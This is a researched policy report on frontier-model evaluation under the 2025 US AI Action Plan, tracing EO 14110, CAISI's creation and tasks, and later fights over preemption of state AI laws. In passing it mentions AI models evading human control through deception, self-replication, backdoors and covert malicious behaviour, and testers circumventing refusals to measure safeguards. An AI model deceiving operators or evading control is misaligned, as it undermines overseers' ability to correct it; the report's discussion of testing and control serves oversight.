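# Frontier Model Evaluation in the July 2025 US AI Action Plan

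## Government testing of AI models before July 2025

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a policy document that the Trump White House published on July 23, 2025, called for lighter regulation of artificial intelligence and faster growth, but kept a role for the federal government in testing the most capable AI models. It assigned much of that work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. CAISI was founded under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. By the time the plan was published, the office had been renamed, had agreements with two leading AI companies, and was still operating after the executive order that led to its founding had been revoked.

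### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when a rival company releases a better one.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Many evaluations measure ordinary skills such as mathematics or programming. Governments have been most interested in dangerous capabilities, meaning skills that could help someone cause serious harm.

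For example, to test whether a model can break into computers, testers might install a program with a known flaw on an isolated machine, give the model access to it, and ask for an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. They repeat this with many programs and count how often the exploit works. A high success rate is good evidence that the model has the skill, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because the model might have done better with other instructions or tools.

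If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for exploits, testers will learn little about its underlying skill from the public version. They need a version without the refusals to measure that skill, and they measure the safeguards by trying to get around the refusals in the public version. Testers cannot tell from a single score whether a model is very capable and well guarded or mediocre and barely guarded.

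In pre-release testing, someone outside the developer evaluates a model before the public can use it. If the testers find something alarming, the developer can still fix the problem or hold the model back.

### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. In the first of its eight principles, he called for standardized evaluations and for ways to test AI systems and reduce their risks before they are used.

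Biden needed a firmer category than "frontier model" and chose "dual-use foundation model". The category covered models that were trained on broad data, generally without human labels, and worked across a wide range of contexts. They had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that they would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities counted even if it had safeguards to stop people from using them.

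Developers cannot know a model's capabilities before training it, so Biden added a criterion they could calculate in advance, the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Secretary set better technical conditions, the reporting duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a specialized model might become dangerous with far less computation. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them if they met certain conditions, including a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at that capacity, a cluster would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

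Using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to make companies report on three matters:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the parameters themselves, which anyone who steals them can use to run the model), and how the company guarded them;
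- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

NIST had 270 days to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

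The reporting duty was compulsory but narrow. In the interim, a company that had run no tests on those subjects had no results to hand over. The section on reporting gave officials no access to the models and attached no consequence to a bad result, so they could not have used it to stop the release of a model that had done alarmingly well at designing a pathogen. Elsewhere in the order, Biden began to build up the government's own ability to test models. He told NIST to start an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the Energy Department to develop tools for assessing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical, biological and related threats.

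Some people, called moderates here, think that advanced AI could be catastrophic but that alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their makers intend, is tractable. Their policy program consists of evaluations, capability thresholds, conditional limits, disclosure and outside checks. Conditional limits are commitments to have stated safeguards in place once a model reaches a stated capability, or else stop work. This report judges the plan against that program.

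### The AI Safety Institute and its agreements with developers

The testing provisions of Biden's executive order gave the work to existing departments and did not name a new institute. The US AI Safety Institute was later set up within NIST. According to NIST, its job was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI systems by developing tests, evaluations and guidelines.

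On August 29, 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called "just the start". According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

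The agreements were voluntary, so a developer could decline to give the government access to a model or withdraw from the arrangement. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST did not announce any promise by the companies to delay a release because of the institute's findings, or any promise by the institute to publish those findings.

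In one respect, though, the memoranda went further than the executive order. Under the order's reporting duty, officials would read what a company chose to tell them about its own tests. Under the memoranda, the institute's staff could examine a model themselves before its public release. This direct access provided a check on companies, which may overlook problems in their own products or understate them. However, the memoranda covered only two companies that had volunteered, while the order applied to every company above its threshold.

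It was unclear whether voluntary testing would replace regulation or lead to it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the announcement amid a growing push to regulate potentially catastrophic risks, citing a controversial California bill. NIST presented the agreements as building on Biden's order and on earlier voluntary commitments by leading developers, so the institute's staff seem to have expected mandatory and voluntary measures to develop together.

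### The revocation and the order for a plan

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of Biden's actions. Two weeks later, the administration said in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) that Biden's order had hampered innovation by placing burdensome requirements on private companies. Trump also reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter of March 17, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), which cited the laws on emergency powers. Biden had used those powers for separate rules about foreign customers of American cloud-computing companies.

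Revoking the order removed the legal basis for compulsory reports on training runs and red-team results. The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic rested on the companies' consent, so the revocation did not by itself end them. From that day, however, no general federal rule required developers to tell the government about a dangerous model, and what the government learned before a release depended largely on what developers agreed to share.

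Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on January 23. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). It gave Trump's science and technology assistant, special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and national security adviser 180 days to deliver an action plan for achieving this. They were to coordinate with his economic and domestic policy advisers, the budget director, and any agency heads they thought relevant. The deadline fell on July 22, a day before the White House published the plan.

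Trump asked the same three officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as the law allowed. This put the AI Safety Institute in an awkward position, since NIST had publicly tied its founding to the order that Trump had just revoked. However, Trump did not mention the institute in Executive Order 14179 and wrote nothing for or against testing AI models, so the plan's drafters were free to decide how to address testing.

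At the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said the coming action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The Associated Press, in a report published by PBS as *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (2025), presented the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

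Vance also argued that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market, and that when such a company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. This suspicion is reasonable, because a large developer can absorb the cost of a mandatory test far more easily than a startup can, and may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals struggle to meet. But the argument is weaker against voluntary testing, which imposes no cost on a company that stays out. It also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since a self-interested company can be right about a risk.

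Vance said in the speech that the administration would protect American AI from theft and block adversaries from gaining threatening capabilities. Near the end, he added that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". He did not mention testing or the AI Safety Institute, but supporters of government testing could still use the speech to argue for it if they presented it as a national security measure and kept it voluntary for companies.

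The request for public comments had come out on February 6, five days before the speech, with a deadline of March 15. It invited views on any relevant policy and listed some twenty topics, including chips, data centers, export controls, the explainability and assurance of AI model outputs, risks, cybersecurity, and technical and safety standards. It did not mention testing and evaluation by name. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments in April.

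### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, seven weeks before the plan appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (It took a further name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026, but it was as CAISI that it received its work under the plan.) In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security". The center would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The department listed six tasks for it:

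1. Write guidelines and best practices, with other parts of NIST, for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
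3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence that could come with using adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other covert, malicious behavior.
5. Develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations with other parts of the government, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.
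6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

The center kept the institute's voluntary agreements, its evaluation of dangerous capabilities, its guidelines and its place inside NIST. It also received two tasks devoted to foreign models. The largest reversal was in its international role. In 2024 the institute had planned to work with its British counterpart on making American models safer, but in 2025 Lutnick wanted the center to defend American companies against foreign regulators.

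The Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name and list of tasks. It also dropped the broad aim of addressing the risks of advanced AI, and wrote instead of security, national security and demonstrable risks. In 2023 Biden had listed evasion of human control among the dangers that defined the category of models his executive order covered, and had asked for test results on self-replication. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks include neither. He introduced his examples with "such as", so CAISI could still take up the other two, but a risk that nobody has yet seen in real-world use is difficult to call demonstrable. The department mentioned covert, malicious behavior only in connection with adversaries' systems, although an American model that deceived its operators would be just as much of a problem.

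Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift toward the potential of commercial AI, while the institute continued to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and credited this to support from both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece a month after the announcement, saw a pivot from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competitiveness.

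MacKenzie had the better case about the testing itself, since Lutnick kept both the agreements and the evaluations when he could easily have ended them. Carvao was closer to right about the office's purpose, which Lutnick narrowed in June 2025. An evaluator can run an identical cyber test under either name, but the choice of which dangers to test for next depends on what the office is for.

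## What the plan says about evaluation and what it assigns to CAISI

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) names CAISI in 16 recommended actions, spread across 11 of its 30 sections. Some are in sections where a reader interested in model testing might not look, such as those on AI adoption, secure data centers and incident response. A few of the actions repeat tasks from the list of six that Lutnick gave CAISI seven weeks earlier.

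### Authors and structure

In January, Trump assigned the plan to his science and technology assistant, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser. In July, those posts were held respectively by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state, and all three signed the plan. Trump did not sign it, though a quotation from him opens the document. Kratsios also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which led the drafting and was to oversee the plan's implementation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the background paper for a hearing at which Kratsios was the only witness. The agencies that would have to carry out the plan commented on drafts. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that their comments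 had consistently improved it.

The plan has three pillars: AI innovation, infrastructure such as data centers and power plants, and international diplomacy and security. Each pillar's sections open with a short argument and end with a bulleted list of "Recommended Policy Actions". Steakin (2025), in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, put the number of actions at over 90. There are 103 bullets: 58 in the first pillar, 29 in the second and 16 in the third. Curl sorted the actions by agency, checked them by hand and counted 125 to 150, depending on how collaborations are counted. Many bullets contain several instructions, so no total is exactly right. The counts below are of bullets.

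The plan uses the word "evaluation" for several kinds of test. The first pillar, under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", describes evaluations as the AI industry's way of assessing performance and reliability, and as useful in regulated industries. A hospital, for example, could use such a test to find out how often a model misreads a scan. In the third pillar, evaluations concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. A section on free speech calls for evaluating whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

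Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan, but that people who work on AI safety would recognize many of its concepts, including model evaluation and AI control.

### Legal force

The plan's stated objective is to "articulate policy recommendations". *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the contents as "nonbinding policy goals". An executive order is stronger because the president uses it to instruct agencies directly and can set deadlines, as Biden did in 2023. None of the plan's 103 bullets has a completion date. The closest it comes to a schedule is recommending that CAISI host meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year.

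The plan came without new money, which only Congress can appropriate. Ball wrote that agencies could take the recommended steps with "existing funding and statutory authorities" over the next one to three years. This was a tight limit for CAISI, since a recommendation cannot give an office powers it lacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had pointed out in June that Congress had passed no law creating broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI. The plan mentioned the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make companies report, only once, in a list of ways to pay for manufacturing technology.

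CAISI has no power to issue regulations, as Steptoe noted. In late November 2026, NIST's web page for the office, by then renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still described it in much the same terms. According to the page, the office works through voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations.

An agency that ignored a recommended action would therefore break no law, and the plan gave AI companies no new obligations to CAISI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. Within the government, the plan's force is political, because agency heads know that the White House wants the recommended actions taken. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*,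 put the section on evaluating national security risks first among the parts he welcomed, but he warned that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action.

The White House issued three executive orders on the day it released the plan. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* explains that one of them turned a recommendation from the plan into an instruction to agencies to buy only large language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the House Science Committee, a developer could satisfy the neutrality requirement by releasing certain information about its model, such as its evaluations. The other two orders dealt with AI exports and permits for data centers. None of the three turned the plan's recommendations on dangerous capabilities into instructions.

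CAISI exists by decision of the Commerce Department, which created the office and later renamed it. Some members of Congress want to put it into law. The House Science Committee approved a bill in 2024 to authorize a similar center, and in 2026 the trade news site MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte planned to introduce a bill to codify CAISI. A draft bill dated April 21 from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) also has a section on CAISI.

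### Every action that names CAISI

The plan names CAISI in 17 bullets: seven in the first pillar and five each in the second and third. The last bullet repeats an earlier one word for word, so there are 16 distinct tasks. In the table, "leads" means that the plan makes CAISI the only leader, "shares the lead" means that it names CAISI together with other bodies, and "advises" means that others should consult CAISI. The label for the evaluation guidelines is a judgment, since the plan says only that NIST, "including CAISI", should publish them.

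| Pillar and section | Task | Partners | CAISI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Free speech | Study Chinese frontier models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish evaluations "as appropriate" | None named | Leads |
| I. AI adoption | Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security | Intelligence agencies, Energy Department, National Security Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy | Collaborates |
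| I. Interpretability, control and robustness | Start a technology program on interpretability (explaining a model's outputs by examining its internal workings), AI control (keeping a system within its permitted actions even if it is not trustworthy) and adversarial robustness (resisting attempts to make a model misbehave) | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (leads), National Science Foundation | Collaborates |
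| I. Interpretability, control and robustness | Organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security flaws | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, National Science Foundation, universities | Collaborates |
| I. Evaluations ecosystem | Publish guidelines and resources so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations | Rest of NIST | Shares the lead |
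| I. Evaluations ecosystem | Hold meetings at least twice a year on building evaluations | Federal agencies, researchers | Convenes |
| I. Protecting AI innovations | Help American developers guard against hackers, insider threats and other security risks | Defense and Homeland Security Departments, intelligence agencies, developers | Shares the lead |
| II. High-security data centers | Write technical standards for data centers that handle military and intelligence work | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, rest of NIST, industry, federally funded research centers | Shares the lead |
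| II. Critical infrastructure | Set up a center for sharing information about AI security threats | Homeland Security Department (leads), Office of the National Cyber Director | Collaborates |
| II. Secure-by-design AI | Publish an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance, meaning grounds for trusting a system | Office of the Director of National Intelligence (leads), Defense Department | Advises |
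| II. Incident response | Work AI into the standards, frameworks and tools of incident response teams | Rest of NIST, AI and cybersecurity companies | Shares the lead |
| II. Incident response | Revise federal cyber-incident playbooks to cover AI and make agencies' security chiefs consult AI officials | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (owns the playbooks), officials in other agencies | Advises |
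| III. Frontier model risks | Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks | Developers, agencies with CBRNE and cyber expertise | Leads |
| III. Frontier model risks | Assess security flaws and malign influence in adversaries' AI systems, compare American and adversary capabilities, and track foreign adoption and competition | National security agencies | Leads |
| III. Frontier model risks | Recruit leading AI researchers | Rest of NIST, Energy and Defense Departments, intelligence agencies, all of which should recruit too | Recruits |
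| III. Frontier model risks | Build, maintain and update national security evaluations | National security agencies, research institutions | Collaborates |
| III. Biosecurity | The same bullet, word for word | The same | Collaborates |

The plan makes CAISI the sole leader only in testing models. CAISI is to test American frontier models for national security risks, adversaries' systems for security flaws and foreign influence, and Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Lutnick had already given it the first two jobs in June, partly in the same words, so only the third was a new job for CAISI to lead.

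Most of the work the White House added is shared with other agencies. Thirteen of the 16 tasks involve agencies outside the Commerce Department, and CAISI can't give any of them orders. For example, the Department of Homeland Security leads on the center for sharing threat information, so CAISI could do little if the department never set it up. NIST, which includes CAISI, is one of four leaders on the standards for secure data centers.

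CAISI needs other agencies' help even with the evaluations it leads. Its mandate covers unclassified evaluations, while much of what the government knows about nuclear weapons is classified, so a serious test of nuclear risks presumably has to involve the Energy Department. The plan calls for collaboration with "other agencies with relevant expertise" but does not name them or specify what each should contribute. There is a good case for cooperation because CAISI could hardly reproduce all their expertise on its own. According to the House Science Committee, the Energy Department has some of the nation's top technical experts on AI, and its national laboratories already have partnerships with leading American AI companies. These partnerships also give companies a route into the government besides CAISI, which Lutnick had called industry's primary point of contact.

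The AI Action Plan assigns some evaluation work to other offices without mentioning CAISI. It gives the science of measuring and evaluating models to NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies. It calls on the Commerce Department to convene the NIST AI Consortium to find reliable techniques and metrics, and on the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to pay for testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings. CAISI may well do part of NIST's share. Lutnick had asked CAISI to defend American companies against foreign regulation, but the plan assigns diplomacy on AI governance to the State and Commerce Departments without naming CAISI.

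The drafters may have repeated the bullet on national security evaluations deliberately, since biological weapons are among the risks they wanted CAISI to test for, or the duplicate may be an editing mistake. The biosecurity version does not specify which biological skills to test.

### What the text leaves out

The plan asks CAISI to evaluate "frontier AI systems" without defining them, either by computing power, as Biden did, or by capability. It names areas of risk but sets no threshold for how much help with a pathogen or a cyberattack would be too much. If CAISI reported that a model had doubled its score on a hacking test, officials could not tell from the plan whether to worry. A conditional limit needs a threshold because people must agree in advance on which result calls for stronger safeguards.

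The plan directs CAISI to carry out its evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers" but does not require developers to submit their models. It does not mention the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, ask for new ones, or specify whether testing should happen before or after a model's release. If a developer refuses to cooperate, CAISI can test only the public version of its model, with its refusals in place.

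The Action Plan says the testing is meant to understand risks as they emerge, but no bullet requires anyone to act on a finding. Its section on open models says that whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer". This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters. If CAISI found a dangerous capability in one after its release, the developer could not take back the copies people had already downloaded.

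The plan makes much firmer demands in other areas. Its biosecurity section would require research institutions that receive federal funds to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from providers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan also recommends that the government contract only with large language model developers who keep their systems free of "top-down ideological bias". It could have recommended a similar purchasing rule for developers that refuse testing, without waiting for Congress to create a regulator. One argument against such a rule is that CAISI depends on the companies' goodwill, and a developer that expects to lose contracts because of testing may share less. But the rule would also give developers that want federal business a reason to take part.

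Evaluations could still have consequences later, because the Action Plan says regulators should, over time, explore using them when applying existing law. Steptoe thought that CAISI's findings could prompt regulation if they exposed risks that existing rules could address. That would work better for products that already have a regulator, such as medical devices, than for general-purpose models, which have no regulator of their own.

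Among the plan's bullets on testing models, only the one about Chinese Communist Party talking points mentions publishing evaluations, and only "as appropriate". The plan leaves open whether CAISI should publish its evaluations of American models. CAISI would have good reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, and developers have trade secrets to protect. However, if it published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether a developer had fixed a problem before releasing a model.

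The AI Action Plan's introduction promises to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", but no bullet explicitly assigns that job to an agency. The risks the plan lists for frontier models are cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons and new security vulnerabilities. It raises the possibility that a system might itself behave maliciously only when discussing adversaries' models, as Lutnick had.

A general requirement to submit models would probably have needed an act of Congress or an emergency power like the one Biden used. The other omissions are easier to fix. If the Commerce Department and the developers were willing, CAISI could set thresholds for its own tests, ask for models before release and adopt a policy on publishing, all within voluntary agreements.

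## The deregulatory and competitive framing around the provisions

The AI Action Plan's first list of actions is headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The plan also calls for the government to test AI models, for reasons that an opponent of regulation could accept. Testing would help the United States prepare for its adversaries' AI, use AI in its own defense, and persuade cautious businesses to adopt it. The plan never argues that a company might build a model too dangerous to release.

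### The case for testing

The White House makes its fullest argument in the section on national security risks:

1. The most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks to national security, for example by helping with cyberattacks or CBRNE weapons.
2. American companies currently lead the world in AI capabilities.
3. Foreign adversaries will probably have similar capabilities in the near future.
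4. The dangers in American models are therefore a preview of what adversaries will soon be able to do.
5. The government needs to understand these dangers as they emerge in order to defend the country.

On this argument, testing an American model helps officials learn what other countries could do with a similar one. If CAISI finds that a model can discover flaws in the software that runs power stations, officials can warn the operators, who can fix the flaws before a rival has a similar model. The finding is useful even if the American developer guards its model perfectly.

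The value of the preview depends on the size of the American lead. If rivals are only a few months behind, defenders have only a few months to prepare, and testing a model after its release uses up some of that time. This is a good reason for pre-release testing, although the plan does not call for it. The argument also fits badly with the plan's enthusiasm for open-weight models, because an adversary can download one on the day it is released, which ends the preview.

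The AI Action Plan gives a different reason in its section on interpretability. Engineers understand in general how large language models work, but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. The plan concludes that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and in other work where lives are at stake. Many safety researchers start from the same observation, but some of them worry that an unpredictable model could act against its developer's wishes, while the plan treats unpredictability mainly as a problem for the customer.

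The plan also supports evaluation for a commercial reason. The White House thought that slow adoption by large organizations was holding AI back more than any shortage of good models. It blamed distrust, poor understanding, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. A bank, for example, may hesitate to let a model screen payments for fraud until it knows how often the model will be wrong, which an evaluation can estimate. The plan therefore recommends setting up places where companies can try out AI tools and share the results, with help from regulators and from NIST's evaluation work.

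People who make the safety argument agree with the White House that powerful models may be dangerous. They add that safeguards can fail and that competitive pressure may lead a company to release a model anyway. They therefore want someone outside the company to test the model first, and the release to wait if the results are bad. The White House went only as far as understanding the risk and preparing for it.

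The Action Plan does aim to restrict access to dangerous materials in one area, biosecurity. The DNA screening it proposes could stop a malicious customer even if a model had told that customer what to order. This is a reasonable way to reduce the danger without regulating AI, because anyone who wants to make a pathogen needs physical materials. The same approach does not work for cyberattacks, since an attacker with a capable model and a computer may need nothing else.

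The White House's argument and the safety argument often call for the same tests, and the difference between them only becomes important after a bad result. Officials who accept either argument would warn the people who might be attacked, but those who accept the safety argument would also ask the developer to wait.

### What the plan would remove

The first deregulatory action is to ask the public which federal regulations hinder AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and rules, would then work with all agencies to revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" holds back AI development or use. This covers guidance documents and agreements between agencies as well as binding regulations. There is no exception for documents about safety, but the word "unnecessarily" would let officials keep the ones they thought useful.

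The plan also recommended a review of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Officials would check that no investigation opened under Biden relied on legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. They would also review the commission's final orders and settlements and try to change or cancel any that impose such a burden. This could work against the plan's suggestion that regulators use evaluations in applying existing law, because the FTC would be an obvious agency to act if an evaluation showed that a company had made false claims about its model.

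The AI Action Plan calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that organizations can use to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The plan does not assign any of these topics to CAISI, so the change would not directly affect tests for cyberattacks or weapons. But it shows that the White House was willing to tell a measurement agency which risks to leave out of its guidance.

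America's AI Action Plan leaves the decision to release an open model to its developer, but it also calls for the Commerce Department to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. It notes that startups can adapt these models freely, that organizations can use them without sending sensitive data to another company, and that academics need them for rigorous experiments. These are real benefits, but the plan does not weigh them against the risk that someone will misuse a very capable open model.

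The plan also targeted state AI laws. OMB would work with agencies that award AI funding so that they consider a state's AI rules and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. The plan added that states should remain free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much, but it did not explain what makes a law prudent.

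On July 1, 2025, three weeks before the White House published the plan, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The plan's conditions on federal money were a milder way to discourage the same laws.

### Federal pressure on state laws

Trump went well beyond the plan on December 11, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups, and that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws. Until then,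 he gave officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws. It had to include any that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- States with laws on that list would lose part of their money from a federal program for high-speed internet, as far as the law allowed. Agencies would also consider making other grants conditional on a state having no such law or agreeing not to enforce it.
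- The FCC would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC would explain when federal law on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

Trump also asked two advisers to draft legislation. He told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own purchase and use of AI. He left room for other exceptions but did not name catastrophic risk as one. His instruction about disclosure particularly threatened state laws on frontier models, which work largely by requiring companies to disclose information.

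A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump needed courts, agencies or Congress to act, or states to back down.

Colorado did partly give way. In 2024 it had passed a broad law on AI systems, which Trump criticized by name in his order. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026, and EPIC complained that it dropped many testing requirements. However, Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), so federal pressure may not have been the main reason for the change.

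In Utah, the White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. It would also have required companies with popular chatbots that minors might use to publish child protection plans, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

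The FTC took longer to act, voting 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. In November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI enforcement. The new group would absorb the department's "prior AI Task Force", according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*, but it is unclear whether that was the group Trump had created to challenge state laws.

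Only Congress could fully override state laws, and the House proposals to do so changed considerably during 2026. The White House published a framework for legislation on March 20. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze.

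Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a system of model cards (public summaries of a model's properties), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws to AI companies.

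Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal law did. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

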